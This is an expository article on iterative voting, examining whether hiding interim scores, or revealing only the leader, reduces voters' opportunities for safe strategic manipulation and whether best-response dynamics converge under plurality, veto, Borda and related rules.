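# Iterative voting and the effect of hiding interim scores on strategic voting

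## How a voter uses a running count

In iterative voting, voters see some result of the current ballots and can change their own, repeatedly, before the outcome becomes final. Committees do this when they take a show of hands, talk, and take another, as do friends picking a date on Doodle, an online scheduling tool where anyone can log in again and change their answers. The interim tally is the candidates' scores while people can still cast or change ballots.

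A voter who sees the running count learns where her ballot could matter. If her favourite is a distant third and the two leaders are level, she may vote for whichever leader she prefers. An organiser who wants people's real preferences can hide the scores until voting ends, and the question is how much strategic voting that prevents. Answering it requires voting theory, the mathematical study of how rules turn ballots into winners, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

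### Rules that add up points

Under a score-based rule each ballot gives points to candidates and the highest total wins. Dery, Tassa and Yanai (2021), in *Fear Not, Vote Truthfully*, describe the whole family with one formula. Voter $n$ hands in a list of points, with an entry $w_n(m)$ for each candidate $m$, and the score of candidate $m$ is the sum over all $N$ voters:

$$w(m) = w_1(m) + w_2(m) + \dots + w_N(m)$$

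Five well-known rules differ only in which lists a voter may hand in.

| Rule | What a ballot may contain | Points to A, B, C from a voter who ranks A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One point for one candidate | 1, 0, 0 |
| Veto | One point for every candidate except one | 1, 0, 1 |
| Borda | With M candidates, M − 1 points for the first choice, one fewer for each place below, none for the last | 2, 0, 1 |
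| Approval | One point for each candidate the voter approves of | 1, 0, 0 or 1, 0, 1 |
| Range | Any whole number from 0 to a fixed maximum for each candidate | With a maximum of 10, perhaps 10, 0, 6 |

Dery and colleagues note that range voting is not usually considered part of this family, but they include it because it fits the formula. They also define approval voting more narrowly than is common, letting each voter approve at most as many candidates as there are seats. With a single seat, that would make approval the same as plurality with the option of a blank ballot. In the usual version, which Meir's survey chapter *Iterative Voting* (2017) also uses, a voter may approve any subset of the candidates.

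The voting rule can change the winner even when everyone votes sincerely. In an election with seventeen voters and three candidates, suppose seven voters rank A first, then C, then B, seven rank B, C, A, and three rank C, B, A. If they all vote sincerely, veto gives A, B and C 7, 10 and 17 points, and Borda gives them 14, 17 and 20, so C wins under both. Plurality counts only first choices, so the scores are 7, 7 and 3, and C comes last.

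That plurality count also needs a tie-breaking rule, since A and B are level. Much of the theory uses a fixed order of candidates that everyone knows in advance, called lexicographic tie-breaking. Other work uses a random draw among the leaders. With the fixed order A, then B, then C, A wins here.

### Truthful ballots, strategic ballots and best responses

A truthful ballot follows the voter's real preferences. Under plurality she votes for her first choice, under veto she withholds the point from her last choice, and under Borda she submits her true ranking. In a truthful profile, every voter's ballot is truthful. Approval can allow more than one truthful ballot, as its two entries in the table suggest. A voter who ranks A, C, B can approve A alone or both A and C without misstating her preferences. Meir therefore leaves approval out when defining a truthful vote.

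A strategic ballot deliberately departs from the voter's true preferences to get a better result. In *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014) start from Fisher's 2004 definition of such a voter as someone who votes for a party she believes is more likely to win than her favourite, in order to have the most influence on who wins. They identify two components in this definition, belief and influence. An interim tally directly informs the voter's beliefs, which she then uses to work out how much influence she has.

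Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that every sensible voting rule sometimes rewards strategic ballots, a result known as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a rule always names a single winner, there are at least three candidates, each candidate wins under some set of ballots, and no voter is a dictator whose first choice always wins. Then in at least one situation, some voter does better by misreporting her ranking. A broader theorem of Gibbard's covers ballots that are not rankings, such as approval and range ballots, where the best ballot can depend on how others vote.

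The theorem does not show how often such situations arise. As Reijngoud and Endriss (2012) point out in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, its notion of manipulation also assumes a voter who has seen every ballot. A voter who knows less may be able to gain by manipulating but not realise it, so hiding information could plausibly reduce manipulation even though no rule is immune to it.

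In the standard model, a voter who sees the running count casts her best response, which is the ballot that gives her the best result if all other ballots stay the same. Under plurality, she can work this out from the totals, her own ballot and the tie-breaking rule, without knowing who voted for whom. A voter who always plays a best response is called myopic because she votes in every round as though it were the last. When no voter can get a better result by changing only her own ballot, the ballots form a stable profile, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

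Stability alone is a weak reason to favor an outcome. If all seventeen voters chose A, including the ten who like A least, no single switch would change the winner, so the profile would be stable. Meir and colleagues observe that with three or more voters, every candidate wins in some equilibrium of this kind. The starting point therefore matters, and most analyses start from the truthful profile.

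### Three settings that look alike

People speak of "voting with the results visible" in at least three situations, and a voter faces a different problem in each of them.

Iterative voting lets a voter change her ballot. In the usual model, set out for instance in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024), voters start with some set of ballots, and in each round a scheduler picks one voter, who switches to a best response to the others' current ballots. The process stops when nobody wants to change. The order of moves can affect who wins, and since no one knows who will move next, a voter cannot plan ahead by working backwards from the end. In *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting* (2015), Tal, Meir and Gal ran such votes with groups of three, five or seven people. They report that each participant saw exactly how the others were currently voting, but did not know how they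 would vote in the final round or when that round would come.

In some elections, voters cast final ballots one after another, and later voters can see the count so far. Desmedt and Elkind (2010), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, give as examples roll calls in the US Congress, national elections that span several time zones, and the American primaries, which take months. Late voters adapt to the votes already cast, and early voters may vote to influence later ones. In the paper's model, each voter knows everyone's preferences and works out how all later voters would react to each ballot she might cast. With two candidates, voters remain essentially truthful. With three or more, Desmedt and Elkind found that a voter who reasons this way may abstain for strategic reasons, or even vote for the candidate she likes least.

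An accident in Peru gave some electors access to early results before they voted. Election materials failed to reach thirteen voting centres in Lima on Sunday 12 April 2026, so 55,261 registered electors had to wait until Monday. *Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) recounts that by then two polling firms had released election-night estimates and the authorities had begun to publish partial returns. Sunday's voters could not change their votes, and they could not have been trying to influence Monday's voters, because the authorities announced the extra day only after the polls had closed.

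The most familiar arrangement is a single binding vote preceded by polls. In the other experiment by Tal and colleagues, a participant saw a poll of 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters and then voted once. The voter's uncertainty here is about the poll's accuracy, and *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) attributes part of it to the fact that even an honest pollster cannot ask everyone. A long series of polls, in which people update their stated intentions each time, begins to resemble iterative voting, and Reijngoud and Endriss analyse it in much the same way.

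Researchers sometimes classify the same voting tools differently. Meir and colleagues, in their 2014 paper, list Doodle and Facebook polls as votes cast one after another. Meir's survey lists them under iterative voting, because users can come back and change their answers. The survey's classification seems more useful to anyone running such a poll, since the distinction depends on whether voters can revise their ballots. In both sequential and iterative voting, the organiser controls the interim tally and can hide it, but opinion polls are usually run by someone else.

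### Seventeen voters who can see every score

Suppose the seventeen voters from the earlier example use plurality and can change their votes between rounds. All scores are visible, and ties are broken in the order A, B, C. Everyone votes truthfully at first, which gives A 7 votes, B 7 and C 3, so A leads on the tie-break.

The seven voters who rank A first have what they want. The seven who support B have their worst result, but their ballots already count for A's only serious rival, and moving one of them to C or to A would leave A in front. The remaining three voters rank C, B, A. C cannot win from 3 points by gaining one more, but A and B are tied, so one extra vote for B would make B the winner. One C supporter gives up on her first choice and switches to B. The count becomes 7, 8, 2, and B, her second choice, wins instead of A, her last.

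Could anyone now do better by changing one ballot? The table goes through every possibility.

| Voters | Change of one ballot | New count (A, B, C) | Winner | For that voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who rank A, C, B and vote A | to C | 6, 8, 3 | B | no difference |
| | to B | 6, 9, 2 | B | no difference |
| Seven who rank B, C, A and vote B | to C | 7, 7, 3 | A | worse |
| | to A | 8, 7, 2 | A | worse |
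| Two who rank C, B, A and still vote C | to B | 7, 9, 1 | B | no difference |
| | to A | 8, 8, 1 | A | worse |
| The one who switched from C to B | back to C | 7, 7, 3 | A | worse |
| | to A | 8, 7, 2 | A | worse |

The profile is stable after one move because no voter can get a better result by changing only their own vote. A best response involves only one voter's change, so the profile may not be stable if several voters move together. If all seven A supporters switched to C, C would beat B by 9 to 8, which all seven would prefer. Six would not be enough, because B wins an 8–8 tie against C.

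The switch depended on small details of the tally. If the tie-break had favoured B over A, B would have won the truthful count and no one would have had a reason to move. With one more A supporter, the truthful count would have been 8, 7, 3. A single C supporter moving to B would then only have produced an 8–8 tie, which A wins, so under strict best response she would stay with C.

Many real voters would switch candidates even when their one vote could not change the winner. Meir and colleagues (2014) give an example with 100 voters, split 45, 40 and 15 among candidates a, b and c. A supporter of c who prefers b to a cannot change the winner alone, so by the exact count she has no reason to switch. They still call switching to b the wise strategic decision, because c has no chance and the true gap between a and b may be smaller than the reported one. In their model, the voter therefore treats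 published scores as approximate. She considers a range of counts near the reported one and asks whether her ballot could help in any of them. A voter can thus use a tally to calculate exactly whether her vote decides the result, or to judge roughly which candidates can still win. The second use needs much less precise information, and a decent poll could supply it.

### The claim that secret scores leave nothing to exploit

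Dery and colleagues designed a way of counting ballots that reveals the winner while keeping every score hidden, even from the officials who count. Their main worry is that scores can expose how people voted. They imagine a university department choosing a new colleague by anonymous ballot, where the person counting can see that Bob received no votes although some members had promised him theirs. They also discuss LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate computed from figures that banks submitted. A bank might adjust its figure because others would see the true one as a sign of financial trouble. In both cases people misreport because of who might see what they submit, not to change the winner.

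Dery and colleagues make a separate claim about interim tallies in two sentences of their conclusion. They argue that if nobody can see the candidates' scores during iterative voting, the process itself gives people no "information that could have been used for strategic voting". They add that secrecy "cannot stop strategic voting altogether", because voters may still draw on "polls, rumors and other communication channels".

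*Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) notes that most iterative voting rules require people to know one another's votes in full to compute a best response. For example, a C supporter who switches to B relies on knowing that A and B are level and that C is far behind. If the scores are hidden, she can no longer learn either fact from the voting process.

Even when interim scores are hidden, a voter may still learn something from the count. Dery and colleagues' counting method outputs the winner's name, so running it after every round would announce the current leader each time. They do not discuss whether a voter could use that name, though they accept in a footnote on secure computation that people can always infer something from a published output. They also do not test whether hiding the scores affects strategic voting. They report computing times and data traffic for their method, but no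 experiment on voters or simulation of an iterative vote. The one user study they propose is meant as a first step towards convincing the public that the system is safe.

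## What a voter can work out from the scores, the leader's name or nothing

The leader's name can be enough to make a strategic ballot worth casting, even when every score is hidden. Anyone can check whether a publication rule allows this by writing down what voters will learn, listing every combination of other people's ballots that fits it, and looking for a strategic ballot that helps the voter in at least one of those combinations and harms the voter in none. Reijngoud and Endriss developed this method for opinion polls, but it applies equally to an interim tally, from which voters also learn something about everyone's current ballots.

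### What fits the announcement

An information function takes the complete list of ballots and returns whatever the organiser publishes. This can be every ballot, nothing, or something in between, such as each candidate's score, the order of the candidates without their scores, or only the name of the current leader (winner-only information). Another option is the majority graph, which shows, for each pair of candidates, which one most voters rank higher.

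From the announcement a voter works out her information set, meaning all the combinations of other people's ballots that fit what she knows. Write $b$ for the actual ballots, $b_i$ for voter $i$'s own ballot, $c_{-i}$ for a possible combination of everyone else's, and $\pi$ for the information function. Her information set is

$$W_i^{\pi(b)} = \{\, c_{-i} : \pi(b_i, c_{-i}) = \pi(b) \,\}$$

A voter's information set contains every combination of the other voters' ballots that, together with her own, would have produced the same announcement. One information function is at least as informative as another if, whatever the ballots, every voter's information set under the first is a subset of her information set under the second.

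### When a strategic ballot is safe

A safe manipulation is a strategic ballot that helps in at least one case in the voter's information set and harms in none. Let $F$ be the voting rule, $\succ_i$ the voter's true ranking and $c_i^*$ the strategic ballot. The definition has two conditions:

$$F(c_i^*, c_{-i}) \succ_i F(\succ_i, c_{-i}) \quad \text{for some } c_{-i} \text{ in her information set}$$

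$$F(c_i^*, c_{-i}) \succeq_i F(\succ_i, c_{-i}) \quad \text{for every other } c_{-i} \text{ in it}$$

A rule is susceptible to manipulation under a given kind of publication if some voter has a safe manipulation in at least one truthful profile. If no voter has one in any truthful profile, the rule is immune.

*Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) had introduced essentially the same test a year earlier. *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information* (Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2016) changed one detail by comparing the strategic ballot's result with the actual winner. Reijngoud and Endriss compare it with the truthful ballot's result in each case the voter considers possible. The two versions agree if the announcement reveals the winner, because the truthful ballot then elects that winner in every such case. They can differ when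 voters cannot tell who is ahead, as when an organiser publishes the majority graph of a plurality vote.

### The seventeen voters with less to go on

In the seventeen-voter plurality example, A and B each get 7 truthful votes and C gets 3. A leads on the tie-break, although the ten B and C supporters all like A least. With all scores visible, one C supporter switched to B and made B the winner.

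The table shows how many tallies fit what a voter knows, and what a switch would do in them.

| What voters know | A C supporter moves to B | A B supporter moves to C |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores | Helps in the only tally that fits | Makes no difference in the only tally that fits |
| The order A, B, C, without scores | Helps in 3 of 24, harms in none | Helps in none of 32, harms in none |
| Only that A leads | Helps in 3 of 51, harms in none | Helps in 3 of 51, harms in none |
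| Nothing | Helps in 3 of 153, harms in 9 | Helps in 3 of 153, harms in 9 |

Suppose a C supporter who prefers B to A knows only that A leads. C is not winning even with her vote, so she gives up nothing by moving it to B. A's total stays the same, so either A still wins or B does. The switch makes B win if A and B are level, which happens in three of the tallies she considers possible: 6, 6, 5; 7, 7, 3; and 8, 8, 1.

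A B supporter can reason the same way about moving to C. Her switch is just as safe, but it would help only if C were level with A. C is four votes behind, so the count becomes 7, 6, 4 and A still leads. Her switch also removes the C supporter's chance to put B ahead, because a move from C to B now only restores 7, 7, 3. In this example, hiding the scores but naming the leader prevents none of the strategic voting that visible scores allowed, and it adds a futile kind. Publishing the order of the candidates would have prevented the B supporter's mistake, since C cannot be in third place and level with A.

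If the organiser publishes nothing, neither switch is safe. Suppose the other sixteen voters split evenly between A and C. A C supporter who votes truthfully makes C the winner by 9 to 8, but if she switches to B, A and C tie at 8 and A wins the tie-break. If the others split evenly between A and B, a B supporter who switches to C makes A the winner in the same way.

### Whether her own ballot is already in the count

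Conitzer and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, stating that most voting rules, including plurality, are immune to strategic voting when a voter knows only the current winner. The results differ because in their model the voter learns who leads among the other voters before she casts her own ballot, whereas in Reijngoud and Endriss's model the announcement already includes her truthful ballot.

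If a C supporter knows only that A leads among the other sixteen voters, C might be level with A, in which case her vote would elect C. Of the 54 tallies with A in front, switching to B helps her in three and harms her in three, so the switch is not safe. But if the count includes her vote for C and A still leads, she knows that her vote is not enough to elect C.

In a plurality vote, a voter who has not yet cast a ballot and knows only who is leading therefore has no safe manipulation. But a voter whose ballot is already in the count may well have one, and in iterative voting that includes every voter after the first round.

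### What each rule can withstand

Most of the theorems concern positional scoring rules, in which a voter ranks the candidates and each place in the ranking earns a fixed number of points. These rules include plurality, Borda, veto and $k$-approval, in which every voter gives one point to each of her top $k$ candidates.

Two other rules, Copeland and Maximin, use two-way majority contests between candidates. Copeland scores a candidate by the number of contests won minus the number lost. Maximin scores a candidate by the number of supporters in the candidate's worst contest. Both rules are Condorcet-consistent, meaning they elect the Condorcet winner (the candidate who would win every such contest) whenever there is one.

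The next table combines the results of Reijngoud and Endriss and of Endriss and colleagues with later ones from *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez, 2022). There are $n$ voters and $m \geq 3$ candidates, and a fixed order breaks ties. "Yes" means a safe manipulation exists in some profile.

| Rule | Full ballots | Scores | Majority graph | Winner only | Nothing |
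|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | Yes | No, if n ≥ 10 | Yes | No, if n ≥ 2m − 2 |
| Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if n ≥ 2m − 2 |
| k-approval, k from 2 to m − 2 | Yes | Yes | No, if n is large enough | Yes, apart from a few tiny electorates | No, if n ≥ 2m − 2 |
| Veto | Yes | Yes | Not settled | No, if n ≥ m − 1 | No, if n ≥ m − 1 |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if n is odd |
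| Maximin | Yes | Yes | Yes, if n is even | Yes | No, if n ≥ 3 |

The column for full ballots is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The other columns need separate arguments.

### Why scores are as good as full ballots

A voter who knows the scores under a positional scoring rule can subtract her own ballot's points, add those of any other ballot she might cast, and see who would win. She would learn nothing more about her own options from seeing everyone's ballots. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees a profile in which some voter gains by misreporting her preferences, and the scores let her recognise when she is in that position. Reijngoud and Endriss generalise this, showing that a rule that meets the theorem's conditions is susceptible to manipulation whenever the published information lets a voter compute the winner for every ballot she could submit.

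In *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?* (2016), Veselova proves that, for these rules, the share of profiles in which at least one voter has a safe manipulation is exactly the same with published scores as with published ballots. Releasing only the totals may protect voters' privacy, but it does not reduce individual opportunities for strategic voting.

Under rules that eliminate candidates, a voter may not be able to work out from the scores who would win if she changed her ballot. In a two-stage run-off, for example, the published scores cover every candidate in the first stage but only the two finalists in the second. If changing her ballot would put a different candidate in the final, she cannot tell from those scores who would win that final.

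### Why the leader's name is usually enough

The C supporter's argument works for many voting rules. Once a voter knows who is winning, she can rearrange the candidates she prefers to the winner and leave the rest of her ballot unchanged.

Suppose a voter's third choice is winning under plurality or Borda. If she swaps her first and second choices, the winner's score stays the same and her second choice gains points. Her first choice was already losing with her full support, so the result either stays the same or improves for her. Under $k$-approval, she swaps the candidates in places $k$ and $k+1$, which is safe if she ranks the winner below both. Under Copeland and maximin, a voter who ranks the winner third or lower can again swap her top two.

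This is impossible under veto, because a veto ballot only separates the last choice from everybody else. To take a point from the winner, a voter has to give one to the candidate she likes least, who might be the runner-up. Suppose one of the seven voters who rank A, C, B knows only that C leads. For all she knows, the sixteen other voters all vetoed A. If she truthfully vetoes B, C wins with 17 points to B's 16. If she vetoes C to help A, B wins with 17 points, which is her worst result.

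This protection needs enough voters. With $m$ candidates, Reijngoud and Endriss proved it for at least $2m-2$ voters, and Arribillaga and colleagues showed that the exact threshold is $m-1$. Consider three voters and five candidates, with ties broken in the order A, B, C, D, E. Three vetoes leave at least two candidates with none, and E loses every tie, so E can never win. A voter who ranks the candidates B, C, D, A, E gains nothing by vetoing E, so she can safely veto A instead. If one designated voter's preferences break ties, veto is immune for any number of voters. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) finds that $m-1$ voters are also enough when ties are left unbroken, given a particular way of comparing sets of tied winners.

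Arribillaga and colleagues consider a voter who learns the result and works out which ballots the others might have cast. She regrets voting honestly if another ballot would have been at least as good for her in every case and better in some. A rule never causes such regret if and only if it is immune under winner-only information.

They prove that, with three or more candidates, no rule that uses only first choices can achieve this unless it is a dictatorship. Suppose some voter could gain by misreporting, and another voter has the same first choice but ranks the current winner last. The rule treats their truthful ballots identically, so the second voter can make the same misreport, and it cannot leave her worse off because her least preferred candidate is already winning. Changing the tie-break or adding more voters therefore does not solve the problem for plurality.

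Condorcet-consistent rules that meet a mild monotonicity condition do no better, except with two voters, or with four voters and three candidates. The maxmin rule, which elects the candidate whose lowest place on any ballot is highest, is immune if ties are broken in a fixed order and there are at least $m-1$ voters. Like veto, it gives great weight to the candidates voters rank at the bottom.

Arribillaga and colleagues also correct the $k$-approval result of Endriss and colleagues, whose proof needs a voter who ranks the winner below place $k+1$. No such voter exists with three voters, seven candidates and five approvals each. The three ballots together leave out at most six candidates, so at least one candidate has everyone's approval, and the winner is always in everyone's top five. The rule is then immune, but this immunity arises only when $(m-k)n = m-1$, so it will rarely matter to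 anyone running a vote.

The theorems about rankings do not directly cover ordinary approval and range voting, but the leader's name is useful there too. Reijngoud's 2011 master's thesis, also titled *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, shows that under approval voting, if a fixed order breaks ties, even a voter who sees every ballot never needs to approve one candidate while leaving out another she likes better. She may still gain by switching from one sincere ballot to another. For example, a C supporter who prefers B to A and has approved only C can add B at no risk when she hears that A leads. Under range voting, if she has given C 10 points, B 5 and A 0, she can just as safely raise B to 10, although that score no longer reflects her real opinion of B.

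### Majority graphs and silence

In the seventeen-voter example, each majority contest ends 10 to 7. C beats both A and B, and B beats A. Publishing this graph would tell voters a lot about people's preferences but not who leads under plurality.

A C supporter who sees only the graph cannot safely switch to B. The same graph would result if eight voters ranked A first and nine, including her, ranked C, B, A. C would then be winning by 9 to 8, and her switch would create a tie that A wins. The proof for plurality generalises this by showing that, with ten or more voters, some set of ballots always matches the graph and puts the voter's first choice in a close race with the candidate she is considering.

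Borda is more vulnerable to manipulation, because it never elects a candidate who loses every two-way contest. If the graph shows that a voter's favourite is such a candidate, she can safely move her second choice above it. Under Copeland, a voter can work out the winner from the graph, so the swap described earlier applies. Maximin has safe manipulations when the number of voters is even, though Endriss and colleagues rule them out for profiles in which every candidate loses at least one contest.

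If voters learn nothing, a strategic ballot is much harder to justify. Suppose a voter prefers candidate $x$ to candidate $y$, but her strategic ballot moves $y$ above $x$ and changes the difference between their points. She can't rule out that the other ballots leave $x$ and $y$ almost level, with everyone else far behind. In that case, her honest ballot would elect $x$ and the strategic one would elect $y$.

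This argument needs enough other voters to keep the remaining candidates out of contention. Conitzer and colleagues required at least $6(m-2)$ other voters for positional scoring rules in general, but no minimum for Borda. Reijngoud and Endriss reduced the requirement to $2m-2$ voters in total, so an election with ten candidates needs 18 voters in total rather than 48 other voters. Reijngoud's thesis lowers the total to $m-1$ if it is odd.

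Conitzer and colleagues also claimed that every Condorcet-consistent rule is immune to strategic voting when voters have no information. Reijngoud and Endriss found an exception with four voters. Their rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise elects voter 1's last choice, so voter 1 can gain by misreporting her last choice. Nobody would adopt such a rule, but because of this exception, the general proof covers Copeland only when the number of voters is odd.

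### Why more information cannot make a rule immune

If a rule is susceptible to manipulation under some announcement, it is also susceptible under any more informative one. Suppose a voter who knows only the leader has a safe manipulation, a strategic ballot that gives her a better result in at least one case consistent with what she knows and a worse result in none. Now suppose that one of the cases where it helps is the true one, and that the organiser also publishes the scores. She can rule out some of the other cases but not the true one, so the ballot still helps in the true case and does no harm in the others that remain.

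However, the safe manipulation may appear in a different profile. When the B supporter learns that the count is 7, 7, 3, she loses her reason to move to C. If the count had been 7, 3, 7, she would have known that moving to C was right. More information can therefore stop a particular voter from voting strategically, but it cannot remove every opportunity to do so under the rule. A rule that is immune to manipulation when voters know a lot is also immune when they know less, so veto's immunity when voters know only the winner carries over to a vote in which the organiser publishes nothing.

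### A voter who takes no risks and has no hunches

A voter who manipulates only when it is safe, as defined here, is unusually cautious. She won't manipulate if doing so could harm her in even one case, however unlikely, and she has no opinion about which cases are likely.

With no information, a C supporter's move to B fails the test because of nine harmful tallies, all of which give C at least six votes from the other sixteen voters. If she is confident before the vote that C will get fewer than six of those votes, she can rule out all nine, leaving only the three helpful tallies. This makes the switch safe again, even though the organiser has published nothing. The immunity results for secret scores therefore apply to voters who start with no such belief.

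In other respects the test is too permissive, because a switch counts as safe even if it has almost no chance of changing the result. Veselova proves that under plurality, when people know only the winner and all rankings are equally likely, the share of profiles in which somebody has a safe manipulation approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. In a large electorate, somebody nearly always dislikes the winner enough to have a safe switch, but voters who saw the scores would often know that one ballot could not close the gap. Taken literally, this measure would make winner-only information look worse than full scores. Veselova concludes that it is a poor guide when information is incomplete, and proposes measuring how often a manipulation succeeds, or weighting each voter's incentive by her chance of success.

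Other kinds of caution lead to different choices. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) contrasts this approach with older work by Moulin and by Barberà and Dutta, in which voters judge a ballot by the worst outcome it could lead to. If a voter supports C and knows that A leads, A could win whether she votes for C or B. Judged by the worst outcome alone, she has no reason to switch, even though switching is safe and might help.

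Finding a safe manipulation can also be hard. Conitzer and colleagues consider a voter who knows the other ballots except for a few comparisons between candidates. Under Borda, even with at most four comparisons missing from each ballot, deciding whether she has a safe manipulation is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. There are fast methods for plurality and veto. Conitzer and colleagues present this difficulty as encouraging, but they acknowledge evidence that manipulations are often easy to compute in practice, so an organiser should not rely on it, especially in a small committee.

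The definition also assumes that no one else changes their vote. Veselova and Karabekyan, in *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, compare this assumption with models in which a voter expects some or all of the other potential manipulators to act as well. In the seventeen-voter example, suppose everyone knows only that A leads, and all ten voters who like A least make their safe switch at once. The three C supporters move to B and the seven B supporters move to C, leaving A with 7 votes, B with 3 and C with 7. A wins the tie again, although one C supporter moving alone would have elected B.

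## Whether ballots stop changing when every score is visible

Under plurality, ballots are certain to stop changing if voters move one at a time and each voter who moves switches to the candidate who wins as a result. Under Borda, ballots can keep changing forever, even with only two voters. If all voters revise at the same time, ballots can cycle under plurality too.

### What the answer depends on

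Besides the voting rule, four things matter: the ballots people start with, who moves when, which moves they make and how ties break.

A voter who is unsure of other people's preferences has little reason to start with an untruthful ballot, because she can change it later. People log in when they like, so the organiser rarely controls the order in which they change their ballots. A useful guarantee that ballots will stop changing therefore has to hold for every order.

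An improving move is any change of ballot that immediately produces a winner the voter prefers, even if it is not her best response. In *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016) add the direct reply, in which she votes for the candidate who wins after her move. Under plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order, a voter who can improve the result always has a direct reply that is also a best response, so she can get the best winner available to her using only direct replies.

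Guarantees also differ in strength. Under the strongest, no sequence of improving moves returns to where it began. A weaker one holds whatever order voters move in, provided they make only certain kinds of moves. The weakest, called weak acyclicity, is that from any set of ballots at least one sequence of improving moves leads to a stable one, though other sequences may cycle forever.

### A plurality vote that goes round in circles

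Plurality lacks the strongest guarantee that ballots will stop changing. In an example from Meir and colleagues, Tom always votes for A, Ruth ranks the candidates A, B, C, and Sam ranks them C, B, A. Ties break in the order A, B, C.

| Ruth, Sam, Tom vote for | Count (A, B, C) | Winner | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 1, 1, 1 | A | Sam moves to B, which elects B |
| B, B, A | 1, 2, 0 | B | Ruth moves to C, which elects A |
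| C, B, A | 1, 1, 1 | A | Sam moves to C, which elects C |
| C, C, A | 1, 0, 2 | C | Ruth moves to B, which elects A |

After the fourth move the ballots are back where they started. Every move is a best response, but Ruth gets A elected twice without ever voting for A, the first time by voting for the candidate she likes least. If she had voted for A in the second row, the count would have been 2, 1, 0. Sam could not have changed the winner, and the voting would have ended.

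### Why direct replies bring plurality to a stop

Meir gives a short proof that ballots stop changing when voters start truthfully and change their votes one at a time. A candidate is a contender if she is leading or would lead with one more vote. At the start, every voter votes either for her favourite contender or for somebody who is not a contender. Meir shows that this stays true after every change.

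A voter who is voting for the leader doesn't want to change her vote, because the leader is her favourite contender and the candidates she likes better are too far behind for her vote to elect them. Any voter who does change her vote must therefore have been voting for someone else, so the leader loses no votes. Only the candidate who gains her vote can overtake the leader, and she picks the contender she likes best among those she can elect.

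The winning score therefore never falls, and no candidate outside the group of contenders gains a vote. The group can shrink but never grow. Each time a voter moves, she settles for a candidate she likes less than the one she leaves. With $m$ candidates she can do that at most $m-1$ times, so $n$ voters make at most

$$n(m-1)$$

moves in total. For the seventeen voters and three candidates of the earlier example the limit is 34, and they needed one.

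Meir and colleagues also prove that voting converges from any starting ballots if all replies are direct. When a voter leaves a trailing candidate to elect a new leader, the old leader keeps every vote. Two candidates are now at or above the old winning score, and the abandoned candidate is more than one vote short of it. After any later direct reply, either two candidates are still at or above that score or one is at least a vote above it, so the abandoned candidate can never win again. A voter may also leave the current leader to elect someone she prefers, so she can do this at most $m-1$ times before a move of the other kind. Together these limits allow at most $m^2n^2$ moves, or 2,601 for the seventeen voters. Reyhani and Wilson (2012) reduced the limit to the order of $mn$ for direct replies that are also best responses.

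Meir's argument implies that best responses from a truthful start cannot cycle even if voters are not restricted to direct replies, because when no voter abandons the current leader, every move that changes the winner is direct. Meir and colleagues claim that they can cycle, and give an example with four candidates. However, in the first move of the example, a voter elects B when she could have elected A, whom she prefers, so it is a cycle of improving moves but not of best responses.

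From a truthful start, every move in the proof takes a voter away from a candidate she likes better, so the ballots become less truthful with each step until they stop changing. Voting can also converge on a poor winner. The seventeen voters settle on B, although ten of them prefer C to B.

### How ties and unequal votes can undo the guarantee

The proof relies on a fixed order of candidates for breaking ties. Lev and Rosenschein (2012), in *Convergence of Iterative Voting*, show that if any tie-breaking rule is allowed, no scoring rule is guaranteed to converge. Meir and colleagues adapt their construction to plurality with two voters, where a cycle can start from truthful ballots and no restriction on the moves prevents it.

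A random draw among tied leaders treats the candidates equally, but it makes the guarantee depend on the starting ballots. Meir and colleagues prove that best responses from a truthful start still converge. From other ballots they may not, as in an example with four candidates and these values for each possible winner:

| | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sam | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
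| Tom | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

Ruth votes for A, Sam for B and Tom for X, so the three candidates tie. The tie is worth (0 + 7 + 4)/3, or about 3.7, to Sam, so he switches to X, which then wins outright and gives him 4. Tom now switches to C, because a tie between A, C and X is worth about 4.7 to him. Ruth then switches to X, Sam returns to B, Tom returns to X and Ruth returns to A, so after six moves everyone is back to their original vote.

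This loop continues only if the voters move in a particular order. At the start, Tom also wants to switch, to C, because that would raise his expected value from about 2.3 to 3.3. If he moves before Sam, all three are voting for their favourites and none of them can gain by changing. At each three-way tie in the loop, two voters want to switch, and the process ends if a particular one of them goes first. If each is equally likely to go first, the probability that the loop continues through ten such ties is below one in a thousand.

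Meir and colleagues prove that plurality with random tie-breaking is weakly acyclic, which means that from any set of ballots, some sequence of moves leads to a point where no voter gains by changing their vote. So if every available move has some chance of coming next, the voting eventually stops.

Ballots can keep changing when votes have unequal weight, as at a shareholders' meeting. Meir and colleagues describe an example with three voters, whose votes have weights 1, 2 and 3, and four candidates who start with a few fixed votes. Everyone begins truthfully and every move is a direct best response, yet the lead passes from A to D, C, B, C, B and back to A. They conjecture that every weighted plurality vote can settle under some order of moves, but have not proved it.

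### Veto, approval, range, Borda and k-approval

In the next table, voters change their ballots one at a time and a fixed order breaks ties. The table draws mainly on results collected by Meir and colleagues. The entries for range voting follow from their plurality results.

| Rule | Any best response allowed | Moves restricted in a suitable way |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Can cycle | Always settles, with direct replies |
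| Veto | Can cycle | Always settles, if each mover vetoes the current winner |
| Approval | Can cycle | Always settles |
| Range | Can cycle | Always settles |
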